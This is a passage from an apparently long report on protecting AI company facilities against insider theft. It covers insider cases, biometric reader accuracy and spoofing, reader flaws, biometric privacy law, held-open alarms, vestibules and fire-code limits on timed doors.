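Catching the lent badge sooner might still have shortened the investigation. If a guard had noticed on 4 December that someone else was using Ding's badge, the investigator who questioned Ding on the 8th would have known that he was hiding his whereabouts, and might have searched his network history then instead of accepting a signed statement. That search came three weeks later, after Ding had downloaded the stolen documents from his cloud account to his own computer, less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December. An earlier search might have prevented that download, though the files had already been outside Google's control for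 months.

The measures that address the copying itself are digital: letting fewer people open each document, monitoring outgoing data better, and searching a person's past transfers as soon as one looks suspicious. Google already had the logs it needed for such a search.

### A screen photographed by phone

Network monitoring also has a gap, which a later case illustrates. In February 2026 a grand jury in the same California district charged Samaneh Ghandali, a former Google engineer, her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi and her sister Soroor Ghandali with conspiring to steal trade secrets about phone processors, among other offences. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2026) consists of allegations, and the law presumes all three innocent.

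Prosecutors allege that Samaneh Ghandali sent more than 300 Google files to a messaging service between 2021 and 2023. Google's monitoring detected uploads in July 2023, and the company cut off her access. She signed a statement that she had shared nothing with anyone else. Starting five days later, according to the indictment, her phone was used to photograph Khosravi's work screens, which showed confidential documents from his employer, a chip company in San Diego. Prosecutors say that photographing a screen instead of transferring the whole document was a way to avoid detection.

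They say the phone took about 24 such photographs in 45 minutes on the evening of 6 December 2023. The couple left for Iran the next day, and while they were there someone opened at least 19 of the pictures on her laptop. The FBI later found more than 800 photographs of screens on a laptop it had seized from the family's home.

Both companies restricted parts of their buildings and monitored file transfers. A photograph bypasses the monitoring because no file leaves the company's network, and the door log shows at most that an authorised employee came to work. RAND's proposed ban on personal electronics near sensitive machines would address this inside a controlled room, if enforced. It doesn't help if employees can open the same documents on a laptop at home, so preventing such photographs also requires restricting the most sensitive documents to computers that stay in the room.

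## Fingerprint, iris and retina readers

If the entrance had had a fingerprint reader, the colleague who scanned Linwei Ding's badge would have needed Ding's fingerprint too. OpenAI has fingerprint readers at its San Francisco offices, and Google scans irises at its data centres. A biometric reader can't require an exact match, as a card reader does, because two measurements of the same finger are never quite identical. Whoever sets up the reader has to choose how much difference to tolerate, and any choice produces some errors.

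### What each reader measures

*Biometric Authentication in Automatic Access Control Systems*, guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), explains that fingerprint readers locate minutiae, the points where a ridge in the skin ends or splits. Some also count the ridges between those points. The sensor may photograph the finger, measure the skin's conductivity or bounce high-frequency sound off it. These readers are cheap, quick and fairly accurate, but many sensors are so small that they capture only part of the print. Some people can't give a good print. Bricklayers and bakers may wear their ridges down, and arthritis can make it hard to place a finger correctly.

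An iris reader photographs the coloured ring around the pupil, whose fine texture differs from person to person. The camera uses infrared light, which passes through the pigment that makes eyes brown or blue, so the texture shows equally well in eyes of any colour. NPSA rates the iris as the most accurate of the biometrics it covers. However, the reader needs a special camera, and cosmetic contact lenses can hide the pattern.

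A retina reader shines weak infrared light through the pupil and records the pattern of blood vessels in the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The American company EyeDentify sold such readers from the 1980s, mostly to military and other high-security sites. Many users disliked having to put an eye close to an eyepiece and stare at a target. Retinal blood vessels can also show signs of illness, such as diabetes. Iris cameras, which work from further away and need only a picture of the outside of the eye, have largely replaced retina readers. NPSA's list of biometrics generally available for doors does not include the retina.

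The older term "retinal scan" has survived, partly through films. Fisher (2026), a security manager at Honeywell Aerospace, mentions retinal scanners in *Modernizing the Secure Area* as part of the spy-film image of a secure room, and adds that real secure rooms mostly look like ordinary offices. Someone who describes a "retinal scan" at an office or a data centre today almost always means an iris scan.

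Face readers need only a camera, although some add infrared light or build a three-dimensional model. Their accuracy depends on lighting, pose and expression. Software trained on unrepresentative pictures makes more errors for some groups of people than for others. Other readers use infrared light to record the veins in a palm or finger, which are hard to copy because they lie under the skin.

### From a finger to a decision

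To enrol a person, a supervisor first checks their identity, then has them present a finger or an eye several times and confirms that the reader recognises them. The software extracts the features it needs and stores them as a template, a compact record that it compares with later measurements. NPSA recommends enrolling at least two fingers or both eyes, so that a cut finger doesn't lock anyone out.

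The supervisor also prevents fraud. Without supervision, an employee could enrol a friend's finger under their own name, and the reader would admit the friend from then on. For the same reason, NPSA wants different people to administer the system, supervise enrolment and staff the door.

At the door, the reader takes a new measurement, extracts the same kinds of features and scores how similar they are to the template. If the score passes a threshold the operator has set, the system treats them as a match.

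The iris shows this most clearly. In the method that John Daugman, a computer scientist at Cambridge, developed in the 1990s, the template is a string of 2,048 ones and zeros that describes the texture. The score is the share of these bits that differ between the stored eye and the new one:

$$HD = \frac{\text{number of bits that differ}}{\text{number of bits compared}}$$

Iris codes from two different eyes differ in about half their bits, as two series of coin tosses would, while codes from two pictures of the same eye differ in far fewer, perhaps a tenth in mediocre conditions. With a threshold of 0.32, the reader accepts an eye whose code differs from the stored one in 30 per cent of the bits and rejects one that differs in 35 per cent.

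In *How Iris Recognition Works* (2004), Daugman calculated that the iris codes of two different eyes would, by chance, differ in less than 32% of their bits about once in 26 million comparisons, and in less than 35% once in 133,000. Raising the threshold from 32% to 35% makes a false match nearly 200 times as likely, but the reader also accepts more genuine users who blinked or looked away slightly.

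Testers measure two error rates for biometric readers. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the reader wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between a person and their own template that it wrongly rejects. A stricter threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate.

How much the second one rises depends on the software and the quality of the measurements. NIST, the US government's standards institute, has published results for fingerprint software from two companies, NEC and ROC, on single index fingers:

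| False match rate | NEC: false non-match rate | ROC: false non-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.20% | 0.16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.24% | 0.18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.27% | 0.19% |

The strictest setting lets through a hundredth as many strangers as the loosest, while wrong refusals rise by only about a third for NEC and a fifth for ROC. The rise is presumably this small because most of the refused prints are so poor that they would fail at any sensible threshold. An operator with good software therefore gains little from a loose setting, and may do better to focus on cleaner sensors and better enrolment.

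### Current error rates

In April 2026, software from the French company IDEMIA achieved one of the best single-finger results in NIST's *Minutiae Interoperability Exchange (MINEX) III*, a continuing test of fingerprint software for US federal identity cards. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, it wrongly rejected 0.177 per cent of genuine comparisons, or about 1 in 565.

Other fingerprints are harder to match. NIST also tests software that uses each company's own template format, on prints from two American law-enforcement agencies and from border and visa records. The trade news site Biometric Update reported in *NIST fingerprint biometrics test sees Neurotechnology return to top, Imagid debut* that the lowest false non-match rates ranged from 0.30 to 0.47 per cent across the four collections, again at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. According to the company's own page, *PFT III Evaluation*,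 Neurotechnology's software was still the most accurate in April 2026.

For one-to-one iris comparison, the best software in NIST's 2018 evaluation wrongly rejected 0.57 per cent of genuine matches, about 1 in 175, at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. The best fingerprint software had a lower rejection rate, but at a false match rate ten times as high. NIST's current iris test, *IREX 10*, measures searches through a database of 500,000 people. Neurotechnology's *IREX 10 Evaluation* reports that the company's software put the right person first in 99.83 per cent of searches with both eyes and 99.58 per cent with one. Those figures don't measure how often a stranger would get in, because a search always puts somebody first, even when the person isn't in the database.

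IREX 10 attributes most misses to people blinking, moving or looking to one side. Discarding the worst 1 per cent of searches cuts the miss rate by almost 20 per cent. Scanning a second eye helps less than one might expect, because people usually close both eyes when they blink. Door readers have an advantage because the person can be prompted to try again.

Face recognition has become very accurate too. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that software ranked 112th among more than 350 entries on border photographs wrongly rejected 1.08 per cent of genuine matches at a false match rate of 1 in a million. NPSA still considers the face less accurate than the iris, and it may be right about doors with poor lighting. The test results suggest that a good face reader now rarely confuses strangers by accident, so deliberate fakes are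 a bigger problem.

NIST runs its fingerprint and iris software on stored images, which leaves out problems at a real entrance such as cold hands and dirty sensors. NPSA gives a typical false non-match rate of 1 to 5 per cent for biometric systems, several times the best laboratory figures. A company planning its staffing should start from NPSA's range and then measure the rate at its own doors.

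### One record or two thousand

A reader can use a template in two ways. In a one-to-one comparison, the person presents a badge, and the system compares their finger only with that badge's template. In a one-to-many search, the person presents no badge, and the system searches the templates of everyone enrolled for a match.

Suppose that a stranger has stolen a badge and tries their own finger, at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. They get in 0.01 per cent of the time. If the company has enrolled 2,000 people and drops the badge requirement, the same finger gets 2,000 chances to match somebody. With a false match rate $f$ and $N$ templates, the chance of at least one false match is

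$$P = 1 - (1-f)^N = 1 - 0.9999^{2000} \approx 0.18$$

or about 18 per cent, if the comparisons are independent. Nearly one stranger in five could then walk in off the street, without a badge and without faking anything. To bring the risk back to 0.01 per cent, each comparison would need a false match rate of about 1 in 20 million.

Some biometrics can reach such rates. Daugman calculated a false match rate of 1 in 26 million for the iris at a threshold of 0.32. Border agencies do so with fingerprints by taking all ten. Biometric Update's *Identy joins NIST fingerprint biometrics performance evaluation with strong results* reports that one company's software missed a match in only 1 search in 10,000 while wrongly naming someone in 1 in 1,000. A door reader that scans one finger captures much less information.

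The operator of VisionPass, a face reader made by IDEMIA, can adjust its false acceptance rate from 1 per cent down to 1 in 10 million, according to a data sheet from the distributor CSD. The reader can hold 20,000 users as standard. If the rate applies to each comparison, a reader with a full database would admit about 0.2 per cent of strangers at the strictest setting. At the loosest setting, a stranger would almost certainly match someone in a database of even a few hundred users.

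NPSA therefore recommends one-to-one comparison wherever possible. It reserves biometrics without a badge for supervised doors to less sensitive areas, or for an extra check inside a site that people have already entered securely. iTeh Standards' *Biometric authentication for critical infrastructure access control* describes a European specification that also assumes a card or other token is used with the biometric.

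The system must also tie each template to one card. A system that checks only that the card is valid and that the finger belongs to some member of staff would have let Ding's colleague use Ding's card with his own finger.

### Eighty wrong refusals a day

Staff notice a reader's wrongful refusals more than the false matches that worry security managers. If 2,000 people each pass a reader four times a day, they make 8,000 entries. At a false non-match rate of 1 per cent, the reader would wrongly refuse 80 of these, or one every six minutes over an eight-hour day. It would refuse 400 at 5 per cent, the top of NPSA's range, and about 14 at the best rate in the MINEX III results.

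Most systems let people try again. A second try would reduce the 80 refusals to fewer than one if each attempt failed independently, but the failures often come from the same people. The 80 refusals could come from 20 employees with worn fingerprints whom the reader rejects all four times they use it each day. A second try doesn't help them, so NPSA advises enrolling such people again, which may produce a better template.

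Extra attempts also help intruders. If each try has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrongly accepted, three tries give a stranger with a stolen badge a chance of almost 3 in 10,000. That is still small, but limiting attempts matters when the intruder can come back every night. NPSA wants the system to log every failed attempt with the reason, and some specifications for fingerprint readers require an alarm after three failures in a row.

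The readers will still fail to admit some authorized people, so the site needs another way to let them in. This may be a PIN, a phone call to a supervisor or a guard who checks a photograph. An intruder may be able to bypass a fingerprint reader by claiming that it refused them and persuading a guard to let them in. A high refusal rate therefore weakens security as well as annoying people, because the claim sounds normal to a guard who has heard it dozens of times that day.

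Under NPSA's rule, the fallback may be slower than the reader but must not be less secure. A guard could, for example, call up the employee's photograph and ask a colleague inside to confirm who they are. If each check takes five minutes, 80 refusals a day would take more than six and a half hours to handle, and 14 would take a little over an hour. This work is part of the cost of a reader, so a reader with a low purchase price can cost more overall if it produces many refusals.

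### The limits for classified rooms

AI companies that do classified work for the US government meet fixed limits on entry errors. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) implement ICD 705, the intelligence community's directive on rooms for its most sensitive information. The preferred control is a cleared person at the entrance who recognises everyone by sight. If nobody watches the entrance continuously, an automated system must check two of three things: a badge, a PIN and a biometric. The system's chance of admitting an unauthorised person may be at most 1 in 10,000, and its chance of rejecting an authorised person at most 1 in 1,000.

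The specifications don't require a biometric reader, because a badge and a PIN are enough to meet them. A thief with a stolen badge has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN on one try, the same as the chance of fooling a fingerprint reader with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. A PIN does little to stop someone from using a lent badge, because the badge's owner can share the PIN too.

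The limit on refusals is harder for a biometric reader to meet. At 8,000 entries a day, a limit of 1 in 1,000 allows eight refusals. Even a reader that matched the best single-finger result in MINEX III would exceed that on first attempts, so a real system would need second attempts or a second finger.

The manufacturer must certify in writing that its system stays within both limits. Supporting that claim by testing alone takes many people. Under the statistical rule of three, if $n$ independent trials produce no error, the true error rate is below $3/n$ with 95 per cent confidence. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 attempts by strangers, all of which fail. According to GlobalSpec, an international standard for testing biometric door systems covers false accept rates only down to 0.1 per cent, ten times the ICD 705 limit, and anything stricter needs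 customised tests. A buyer should ask how the manufacturer arrived at its figure.

The 2021 edition of the specifications keeps these limits and leaves the chapter on access control unchanged. US intelligence officials overhauled the ICD 705 standards in 2025. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) mentions stricter access control technology among the minor changes but gives no new error rates.

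### Artificial fingers and eyes

A false match rate measures how often a reader accepts strangers who present their own finger. Presenting a copy of an authorised user's finger is called a presentation attack, and the false match rate doesn't predict how often one will succeed. The copy is meant to match, so a stricter threshold may not stop it. NPSA uses a separate measure, the share of such fakes that a reader accepts.

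In the best-known early test, in 2002, Tsutomu Matsumoto and colleagues at Yokohama National University tried soft artificial fingers on 11 commercial fingerprint systems. All 11 accepted them most of the time. Manufacturers have since improved their sensors, but in 2020 Cisco's security research group, Talos, reported an average success rate of about 80 per cent on the phones and other devices that it fooled at least once. It never fooled the Windows laptops in its test. Talos also described the work as slow and difficult, which would probably deter a casual thief but not a foreign intelligence service.

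In 2017 members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, fooled an iris reader too, unlocking a Samsung Galaxy S8 phone with a dummy eye. Neither this test nor Talos's used the readers that guard data centres, which may have better sensors, so the results show that such attacks are possible but not how often they would succeed at a particular door.

To guard against fakes, a reader can check that the finger or eye is real and alive. Depending on the sensor, it can detect blood flow, the way living skin scatters light, or small movements of the pupil. This check has its own threshold and can also make two kinds of error, accepting a fake or rejecting a real finger or eye.

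In LivDet-Iris 2020, an international competition for software that detects fake irises, the winning entry wrongly rejected only 0.46 per cent of real eyes but accepted, on average, about 59 per cent of the fakes, which ranged from printed pictures to artificial eyes. At a building with 8,000 entries a day, it would add about 37 wrong refusals daily. The competitors had not been able to train their software on all the types of fake in the test, and detectors often miss types they were not trained on. A manufacturer's claim to detect fakes therefore means little unless the manufacturer states which types an independent laboratory tested.

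NPSA runs a test scheme for this reason and tells operators of Britain's critical infrastructure to buy only systems that have passed. It considers vein readers particularly resistant to fakes and face readers relatively easy to fool, especially when nobody is watching. A guard beside the reader is a cheap defence, because someone holding up a mask or peeling something off a finger looks suspicious.

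Some developers want to keep checking a person's identity after entry. Biometric Update's *Noblis patents continuous biometric verification for secure access* reports that Noblis, an American non-profit, patented a system in 2026 that tracks a user's face, gaze and blinking throughout a session. The system could detect when an authorised person walks away from a screen, but Noblis hasn't published test results with the patent.

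### Flaws in the readers themselves

A biometric reader is also a small computer on a network. In January 2022 the security company Positive Technologies disclosed a flaw in several IDEMIA fingerprint and face readers, including VisionPass. If the operator hadn't turned on the reader's encrypted connection, an attacker with network access could open the door without presenting a finger or face. IDEMIA told customers to turn on the encrypted connection and planned to make it mandatory in later software.

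In 2024 the Russian security company Kaspersky reported 24 flaws in terminals that the Chinese company ZKTeco makes and other firms also sell under their own names. Some could have let an attacker get past the check, copy the stored biometric data or add an unauthorised person to the database. The log would then show that person's access as normal. Kaspersky advised operators to put the terminals on a separate network, replace default passwords and install updates.

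Good installation limits the harm from flaws that nobody has found yet. Anyone can reach a reader on the outside wall, so NPSA wants the templates and settings kept on the secure side of the door, where removing the reader does not expose them. It also wants a tamper alarm if someone opens the reader or takes it off the wall. The ICD 705 specifications similarly require encrypted lines to equipment outside the room and wiring that people can reach only from inside.

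Templates also need protection during maintenance. NPSA says repair engineers may see error logs but not stored templates, and that staff must delete the data from any unit before it leaves the site. Some systems adjust a template after every successful entry to account for an ageing face. NPSA warns that an attacker can use this feature to corrupt a template, and some specifications for fingerprint readers forbid the feature and require people to enrol again instead.

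### A fingerprint cannot be reissued

An administrator can replace a stolen badge but not a stolen fingerprint. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management said that hackers had taken the fingerprints of 5.6 million people, many of whom had applied for security clearances. Those people will have the same fingerprints for life, and methods of copying them may improve in that time.

Storing templates instead of pictures protects fingerprints less than companies' usual reassurances suggest. A website can store a scrambled version of a password because the user types exactly the same password each time, but a finger never gives exactly the same measurement twice, so an ordinary reader needs a template with the features in usable form. Since 2007 researchers have shown that they can often reconstruct a print from a standard minutiae template well enough for matching software to accept it.

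When biometric data is stored in a central database, a single breach can expose many people. In 2019 two Israeli researchers working with the review site vpnMentor found an exposed database belonging to BioStar 2, an access-control product of the South Korean company Suprema. They reported that it held fingerprint data from more than a million people. Suprema secured the database and later said that the incident had affected far fewer people.

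The Biometric Information Privacy Act, which Illinois passed in 2008, covers fingerprints, face and hand geometry, and retina and iris scans. A private company must tell people in writing what it collects and why, obtain their written release, and publish a schedule for destroying the data. People can sue without proving harm beyond the violation itself, and can recover $1,000 for each negligent violation or $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one.

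One of the largest cases involved access control. In 2022 a jury found that the railway company BNSF had violated the law 45,600 times by registering truck drivers' fingerprints at its gates without proper consent. The award was $228 million, but the judge later set the amount aside and BNSF settled for $75 million. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that every scan counted as a separate violation. Under that rule, a building with 8,000 entries a day would have created potential liability of $8 million a day, even for negligence. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same method. With 2,000 employees, the potential liability is now $2 million for negligence or $10 million for recklessness.

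In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation puts biometric data used to identify a person in the same protected class as health records. An employer may process such data only if one of a short list of exceptions applies. Explicit consent is one of them, but regulators doubt that employees can consent freely when their employer asks. The employer must also show why a less intrusive method, such as a badge, would not be enough. This is easier to show for a room that holds the weights of a frontier model than for a less sensitive area such as a canteen.

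The strongest technical reply to these objections is to store the template on the employee's card. The employee presents the card and a finger, the system compares the finger with the template, and the company keeps no central collection that a hacker could steal. US federal identity cards already carry fingerprint templates. In its 2019 rules for biometric access at work, the French data-protection authority, CNIL, prefers storage under the employee's control and asks employers to justify a central database.

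NPSA lists the disadvantages of storing a biometric template on an access card. A thief who breaks the card's chip gets both the template and the credential, someone who loses a card has to enrol again, and a stolen template may work at every site that accepts the card. Enrolling a separate template at each site limits that damage, but staff then have to enrol everywhere they go. Some cards have their own sensor, so the template never has to leave the card, but these read only fingerprints and have little computing power. For a company with a few sites and much to protect, storing the template on a well-protected card still seems a reasonable choice, because the theft of a card exposes only its holder's template.

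Storing fingerprint data on a card doesn't remove the company's legal duties, because the company still captures the fingerprint at enrolment, and both the Illinois and the European rules apply to that step. If a European employer relies on consent, staff must also be free to refuse without being disadvantaged. Anyone who refuses needs a non-biometric way in that is as secure as the reader it replaces.

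## Timed doors: closing times, held-open alarms, vestibules and delayed exits

A fingerprint reader can identify the person at a door, but once the lock releases, anyone can walk through until the door shuts. One timer limits how long the door stays unlocked after a valid badge read, and another triggers the held-open alarm if the door stays open too long. A clock unlocks some doors in the morning and locks them at night. In a vestibule, the small space between two interlocked doors, the second door stays locked until the first has closed. A delayed exit stays locked for a set number of seconds after someone pushes it.

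Fire rules limit what each of these may do in an emergency. In the United States the position is roughly this:

| Timer | What starts it | In a fire alarm | In a power failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock period | A valid credential | People inside can get out; the outside may stay locked | People inside can get out; the type of lock decides whether outsiders can get in |
| Held-open alarm | The door opening after a valid entry | People leaving may set it off | It stops working unless it has backup power |
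| Daily schedule | The clock | People inside can get out | The lock opens or stays shut according to its type, whatever the hour |
| Vestibule interlock | One of the doors opening | The interlock releases | The interlock releases |
| Delayed exit | Someone pushing the door | The delay ends at once | The delay ends at once |

### Five seconds to close

At an ordinary badge door, the unlock timer starts when the controller releases the lock. If nobody opens the door in time, it locks again. If somebody does, many systems end the unlock period as soon as the sensor detects the opening, so the latch catches when the door swings shut. A short unlock period prevents a stranger from opening the door after the badge's owner has walked away, but it doesn't prevent anyone from entering while the door is still open.

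The closer, the spring device that swings the door back, controls how long the door then takes to shut. The U.S. Access Board's *Americans with Disabilities Act Accessibility Standards* require the closer to take at least 5 seconds to move the door from 90 degrees open to 12 degrees from the latch. This gives people who walk slowly or use a wheelchair time to get through. Doors on spring hinges need only take 1.5 seconds to shut from 70 degrees. The model building codes set no closing speed of their own, according to iDigHardware's *Decoded Door and Gate Closing Speed* (2024), an article on a door hardware website.

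The limit applies to manual doors on accessible routes, and a company can't avoid it by calling an entrance "staff only". In a new building, at least 60 per cent of public entrances must be accessible. The U.S. Access Board's *Guide to the ADA Accessibility Standards* counts an employee entrance with a card reader as public unless security staff verify identities there and admit nobody else, not even an employee's guests. If a building has entrances restricted in this way, at least one of them must comply too. The standards exempt doors that only security staff operate, but the guards must open them for everyone, not just for wheelchair users while other employees badge themselves in.

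Security staff sometimes want doors to close faster. iDigHardware describes a US state agency that was drawing up security inspections for schools and suggested a closing time of three seconds, which the accessibility rule forbids. A follower a few steps behind would get in easily whether the door took three seconds to close or five. A person walking at 1.3 metres a second covers 3.9 metres in three seconds and 6.5 metres in five, although someone starting that far away would have to catch the door's edge because the gap narrows as it swings.

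The Orange County Fire Authority's guideline on California's building code, *Architectural Review* (2026), requires that a door with a card reader always open from the inside without a card, even if the power is out or an alarm is active. The International Code Council's *2021 International Building Code* (2021) is a model text that becomes law where a state or city adopts it. It lets a company record who leaves, but the door must still open without a key or special knowledge unless it meets one of the code's special rules for electric locks. A reader on the inside, which ordinary anti-passback needs, can therefore log departures but can't normally block them. The code also requires a push bar or similar hardware on exit doors in modular data centres, battery rooms and transformer vaults.

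Some doors have magnetic locks that no handle releases. If a sensor unlocks the door for people leaving, the code also requires a button marked "PUSH TO EXIT" within five feet. The button must cut power to the lock directly and keep it off for at least 30 seconds. Because the magnet secures the door from both sides, cutting its power also unlocks the door from the outside, and 30 seconds is long enough for someone to walk 39 metres. A separate latch that opens only from the inside can keep people out during that time.

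### What a held-open alarm can detect

The held-open timer starts when the door opens after a valid entry and resets when the door closes. If time runs out first, many systems sound a buzzer at the door before they alert the guards, because the person holding the door is often still there and can let it close.

The door's closing speed limits how short the delay on a held-open alarm can be. An ordinary entry takes about ten seconds: two to pull the door open, about two to walk through, at least five for the door to close and a moment for it to latch. An alarm set to ten seconds would go off repeatedly in normal use. People with wheelchairs or equipment trolleys need longer, and some systems can give particular badges extra time.

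A longer setting is also a risk because it lets more people enter on one badge. The timer measures only how long the door is open. With the alarm at 30 seconds, the door can stand fully open for about 23 seconds, after allowing for opening and closing. At one person a second, 23 people could walk in on a single badge without setting off the alarm.

In an invented example, a door has 2,000 entries a day, of which 2 per cent last longer than 15 seconds and 0.2 per cent last longer than 30. An alarm set to 15 seconds would sound 40 times a day, and one set to 30 seconds would sound four times. Operators who see 40 harmless alarms a day tend to stop checking them, as staff at the Y-12 nuclear site had before the 2012 break-in. A short setting makes more sense at a data hall with few entries than at a busy lobby. Either setting works well for catching a door that someone has propped open with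 a chair.

During a fire alarm, many doors stay open past their time limits as people leave, so operators learn little from the held-open alarms and have to rely on cameras. Somebody has to check afterwards that every door has closed and locked.

The controller unlocks some doors on a daily schedule, for example opening the lobby at eight in the morning and locking it at six in the evening. In between, nobody has to present a badge, so the access log doesn't show who came in, and a receptionist or guard checks people instead. If that person is absent, for example on a public holiday that nobody entered in the system, the door is left unlocked and unattended. Some systems therefore unlock the door only after the first employee of the day has badged in. The lock can't secure a door that is still wedged open at six, so the held-open timer should start when the schedule ends.

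### Admitting one person at a time

A vestibule handles followers better because it gives the system time to check who is inside before the second door opens. Coram's *Access Control Vestibules*, from a company that sells security systems, describes a sequence much like this:

1. An engineer badges in at the outer door, which opens only if the inner door is shut.
2. She steps inside, and the outer door closes behind her.
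3. The system checks her authorisation. In stricter versions it also counts the people in the space or reads a fingerprint or an iris.
4. If the checks succeed, the inner door releases. If one fails, it stays shut, and she is still outside the protected area.

Each door in an interlocked vestibule typically has a magnetic lock and a position switch (iDigHardware, 2026). When one door opens, its switch signals a controller to lock the other until the first door closes. This ensures that only one door is open at a time, but two people can still walk through together unless something counts them.

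A scale in the vestibule floor can help detect when more than one person is inside, by comparing the load with a fixed limit or with the weight on record for the badge's owner. A fixed limit works poorly because people's weights vary so much. A limit of 108 kilograms would admit two people weighing 50 and 55 kilograms but stop a 100-kilogram man carrying a ten-kilogram bag. Using personal records narrows the range, but the system still has to allow for coats, laptops and tools, and the company has to collect its employees' weights.

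Software can use a row of infrared beams across the passage to work out whether one body or two went through, based on the order in which the beams break. It can count people walking very close together as one, or a person pulling a suitcase as two. Overhead cameras, especially those that measure depth, do better because they can pick out separate heads and shoulders, though a large box or a rucksack can cause errors. Every method has a threshold, as a biometric reader does, and a stricter one catches more pairs but also stops more people who are alone. Combining two methods helps because, for example, a suitcase that the beams register as a second person has no head for the camera to detect.

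A security revolving door applies the same idea in a smaller space. A valid badge lets the door turn far enough for one compartment to pass. Sensors check that compartment, and the door stops or reverses if they detect two people. Google's circle lock serves the same purpose.

Turnstiles are faster than vestibules but less secure. A tripod turnstile counts turns of its arms, but a person can climb over it. An optical turnstile has beams and low glass barriers, and can raise an alarm when somebody follows a badge holder through, but it needs a guard nearby to stop them. The Unified Facilities Criteria of 2006 list the pedestrian turnstile as one example of a simple measure against tailgating. They also describe a timer that blocks a badge from a second entry for a set period, such as half an hour. Unlike anti-passback, this needs no reader on the way out, but it also blocks an employee who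 stepped out for ten minutes. The criteria rate it as less secure than making people badge out.

### Wheelchairs and fires

The accessibility standards bar revolving doors and turnstiles from accessible routes, including automated revolving doors large enough for a wheelchair. A company that puts a revolving door at an accessible entrance must also provide a compliant ordinary or automatic door. This second door might not have a compartment or a people counter, so someone could bypass the revolving door by following a colleague through it. It needs its own reader and alarm, and preferably a guard who can see it.

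A vestibule with two ordinary doors must be fairly large to be accessible. The U.S. Access Board requires at least 48 inches between hinged doors in series, plus the width of any door that swings into the space. If one 36-inch door swings in, the doors must be at least seven feet apart. Two people can easily stand in a vestibule that size, so it relies on sensors to keep them from entering together.

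Through the 2024 editions, the International Building Code and its companion fire code did not cover interlocked vestibule doors outside prisons and jails, so local officials had to approve each one, often with inconsistent results. The 2027 editions add a section on these doors, which will apply only where a state or city adopts it. The National Fire Protection Association did not adopt a similar proposal for its rival Life Safety Code, NFPA 101.

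Under the new section, a vestibule may form part of the exit route from business premises only if the space it serves has an occupant load of ten or fewer. In factories and storage buildings, the occupant load must be below 50. Officials calculate this load mainly from floor area, not from the number of staff usually present. The code's usual allowance for business areas is 150 square feet per person, so a load of ten corresponds to a room of 1,500 square feet, or about 140 square metres.

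If one door sticks open, the interlock could keep the other locked and trap people, so the safety requirements include an override switch for each door, on the side that people leave from. The switch cuts power to the lock directly and keeps it open for at least 30 seconds. The interlock must also release when sprinklers or smoke detectors activate or when the power fails. No exit route may pass through more than one vestibule. *E61-24* (Woestman, Grove and O'Neil, 2024), the proposal behind the new section, included an exception for vestibules meant to slow people who are leaving. With official approval, the switches there may go somewhere else, such as a guard's desk.

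These limits apply to people leaving. Woestman and colleagues say that vestibules that control only entry are more common, and the code doesn't regulate them if people can still get out properly. An office for 300 people can therefore have a vestibule at its entrance if its other exits can serve all 300. Someone inside could open any of those exits for someone outside, so each one needs a sensor and an alarm.

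Revolving doors and turnstiles have their own exit rules. According to Security Magazine, the wings of a revolving door must fold flat when people push hard enough, and the door may count as an exit for at most 50 people or half the building's capacity, whichever is lower. The codes also require a swing door within ten feet of the revolving door. Security Magazine's *Decoding Security Entrances* explains that optical turnstiles can count towards the exits in a building with sprinklers if their barriers open in an emergency. Tripod and full-height turnstiles may not obstruct an exit route, even if they turn freely.

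### Fifty minutes for 300 people

Checking people one at a time is slow. If one person passes every 10 seconds, 300 employees need 50 minutes to get through a single vestibule. 2M Technology, a security vendor, gives a rate of 4 to 10 people a minute for a single-person vestibule, so the same staff would need 30 to 75 minutes.

The length of the queue depends on when the 300 employees arrive. If their arrivals are spread evenly over an hour, an average of five come each minute, and the vestibule can admit six a minute. Random bunching would then cause an average wait of about 25 seconds, by the standard formula for a queue with a fixed service time. If they all arrive within half an hour, ten come each minute, and the queue grows by four people a minute. By the end of the half hour, 120 people are waiting, and the last one will wait 20 minutes. The average wait is ten minutes, so the company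 loses 50 hours of employees' time every morning.

To keep the queue from growing, the number of vestibules $n$ has to exceed the arrival rate $\lambda$ multiplied by the time $s$ that each person takes:

$$n > \lambda s = \frac{10 \text{ people}}{60 \text{ seconds}} \times 10 \text{ seconds} \approx 1.7$$

Two vestibules are enough, and they cut the average wait from ten minutes to roughly ten seconds. But if one breaks down on a busy morning, the long queue returns.

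Miscounts slow entry further. If the sensors wrongly detect a second person in 2 per cent of entries, six of the 300 employees are stopped each morning. If a guard takes a minute to sort out each case, a single vestibule needs 56 minutes instead of 50. The guard will also be under pressure to wave people through, especially with a hundred others watching.

Employees who queue for ten minutes every morning will look for another way in. They may prop open a side door, ask facilities staff to put a reader on the fire exit by the car park, or start walking in through the loading dock. The company may then have a strictly controlled front entrance and several doors with no people counter, which is worse than a decent turnstile that everyone uses. A held-open alarm can detect the propped door, but not a side entrance that management has approved to shorten the queue.

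Faster equipment therefore makes sense where most people pass, and a vestibule where few do. If lobby turnstiles admit one person every two seconds, 300 people can get through one lane in ten minutes, with a guard watching. Ten technicians who work in a data hall need 100 seconds in total to pass through a vestibule at its door. An intruder who follows someone through the turnstiles reaches the office floor but not the servers. This arrangement protects model weights better than research methods, which people discuss on the office floor.

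### Doors that open after a delay

Side doors are also convenient exits for thieves carrying something out. A company usually can't lock these doors because they are fire exits, but it can, within limits, fit them with an alarm and a delay before they open.

On a delayed exit, a person starts the delay by pushing the bar for up to three seconds with at most 15 pounds of force. An alarm sounds at the door, and the lock must release within 15 seconds, after which the next push opens the door. A sign must explain this: "PUSH UNTIL ALARM SOUNDS. DOOR CAN BE OPENED IN 15 SECONDS." The lock stays released until someone rearms it by hand, which gives security staff a reason to investigate.

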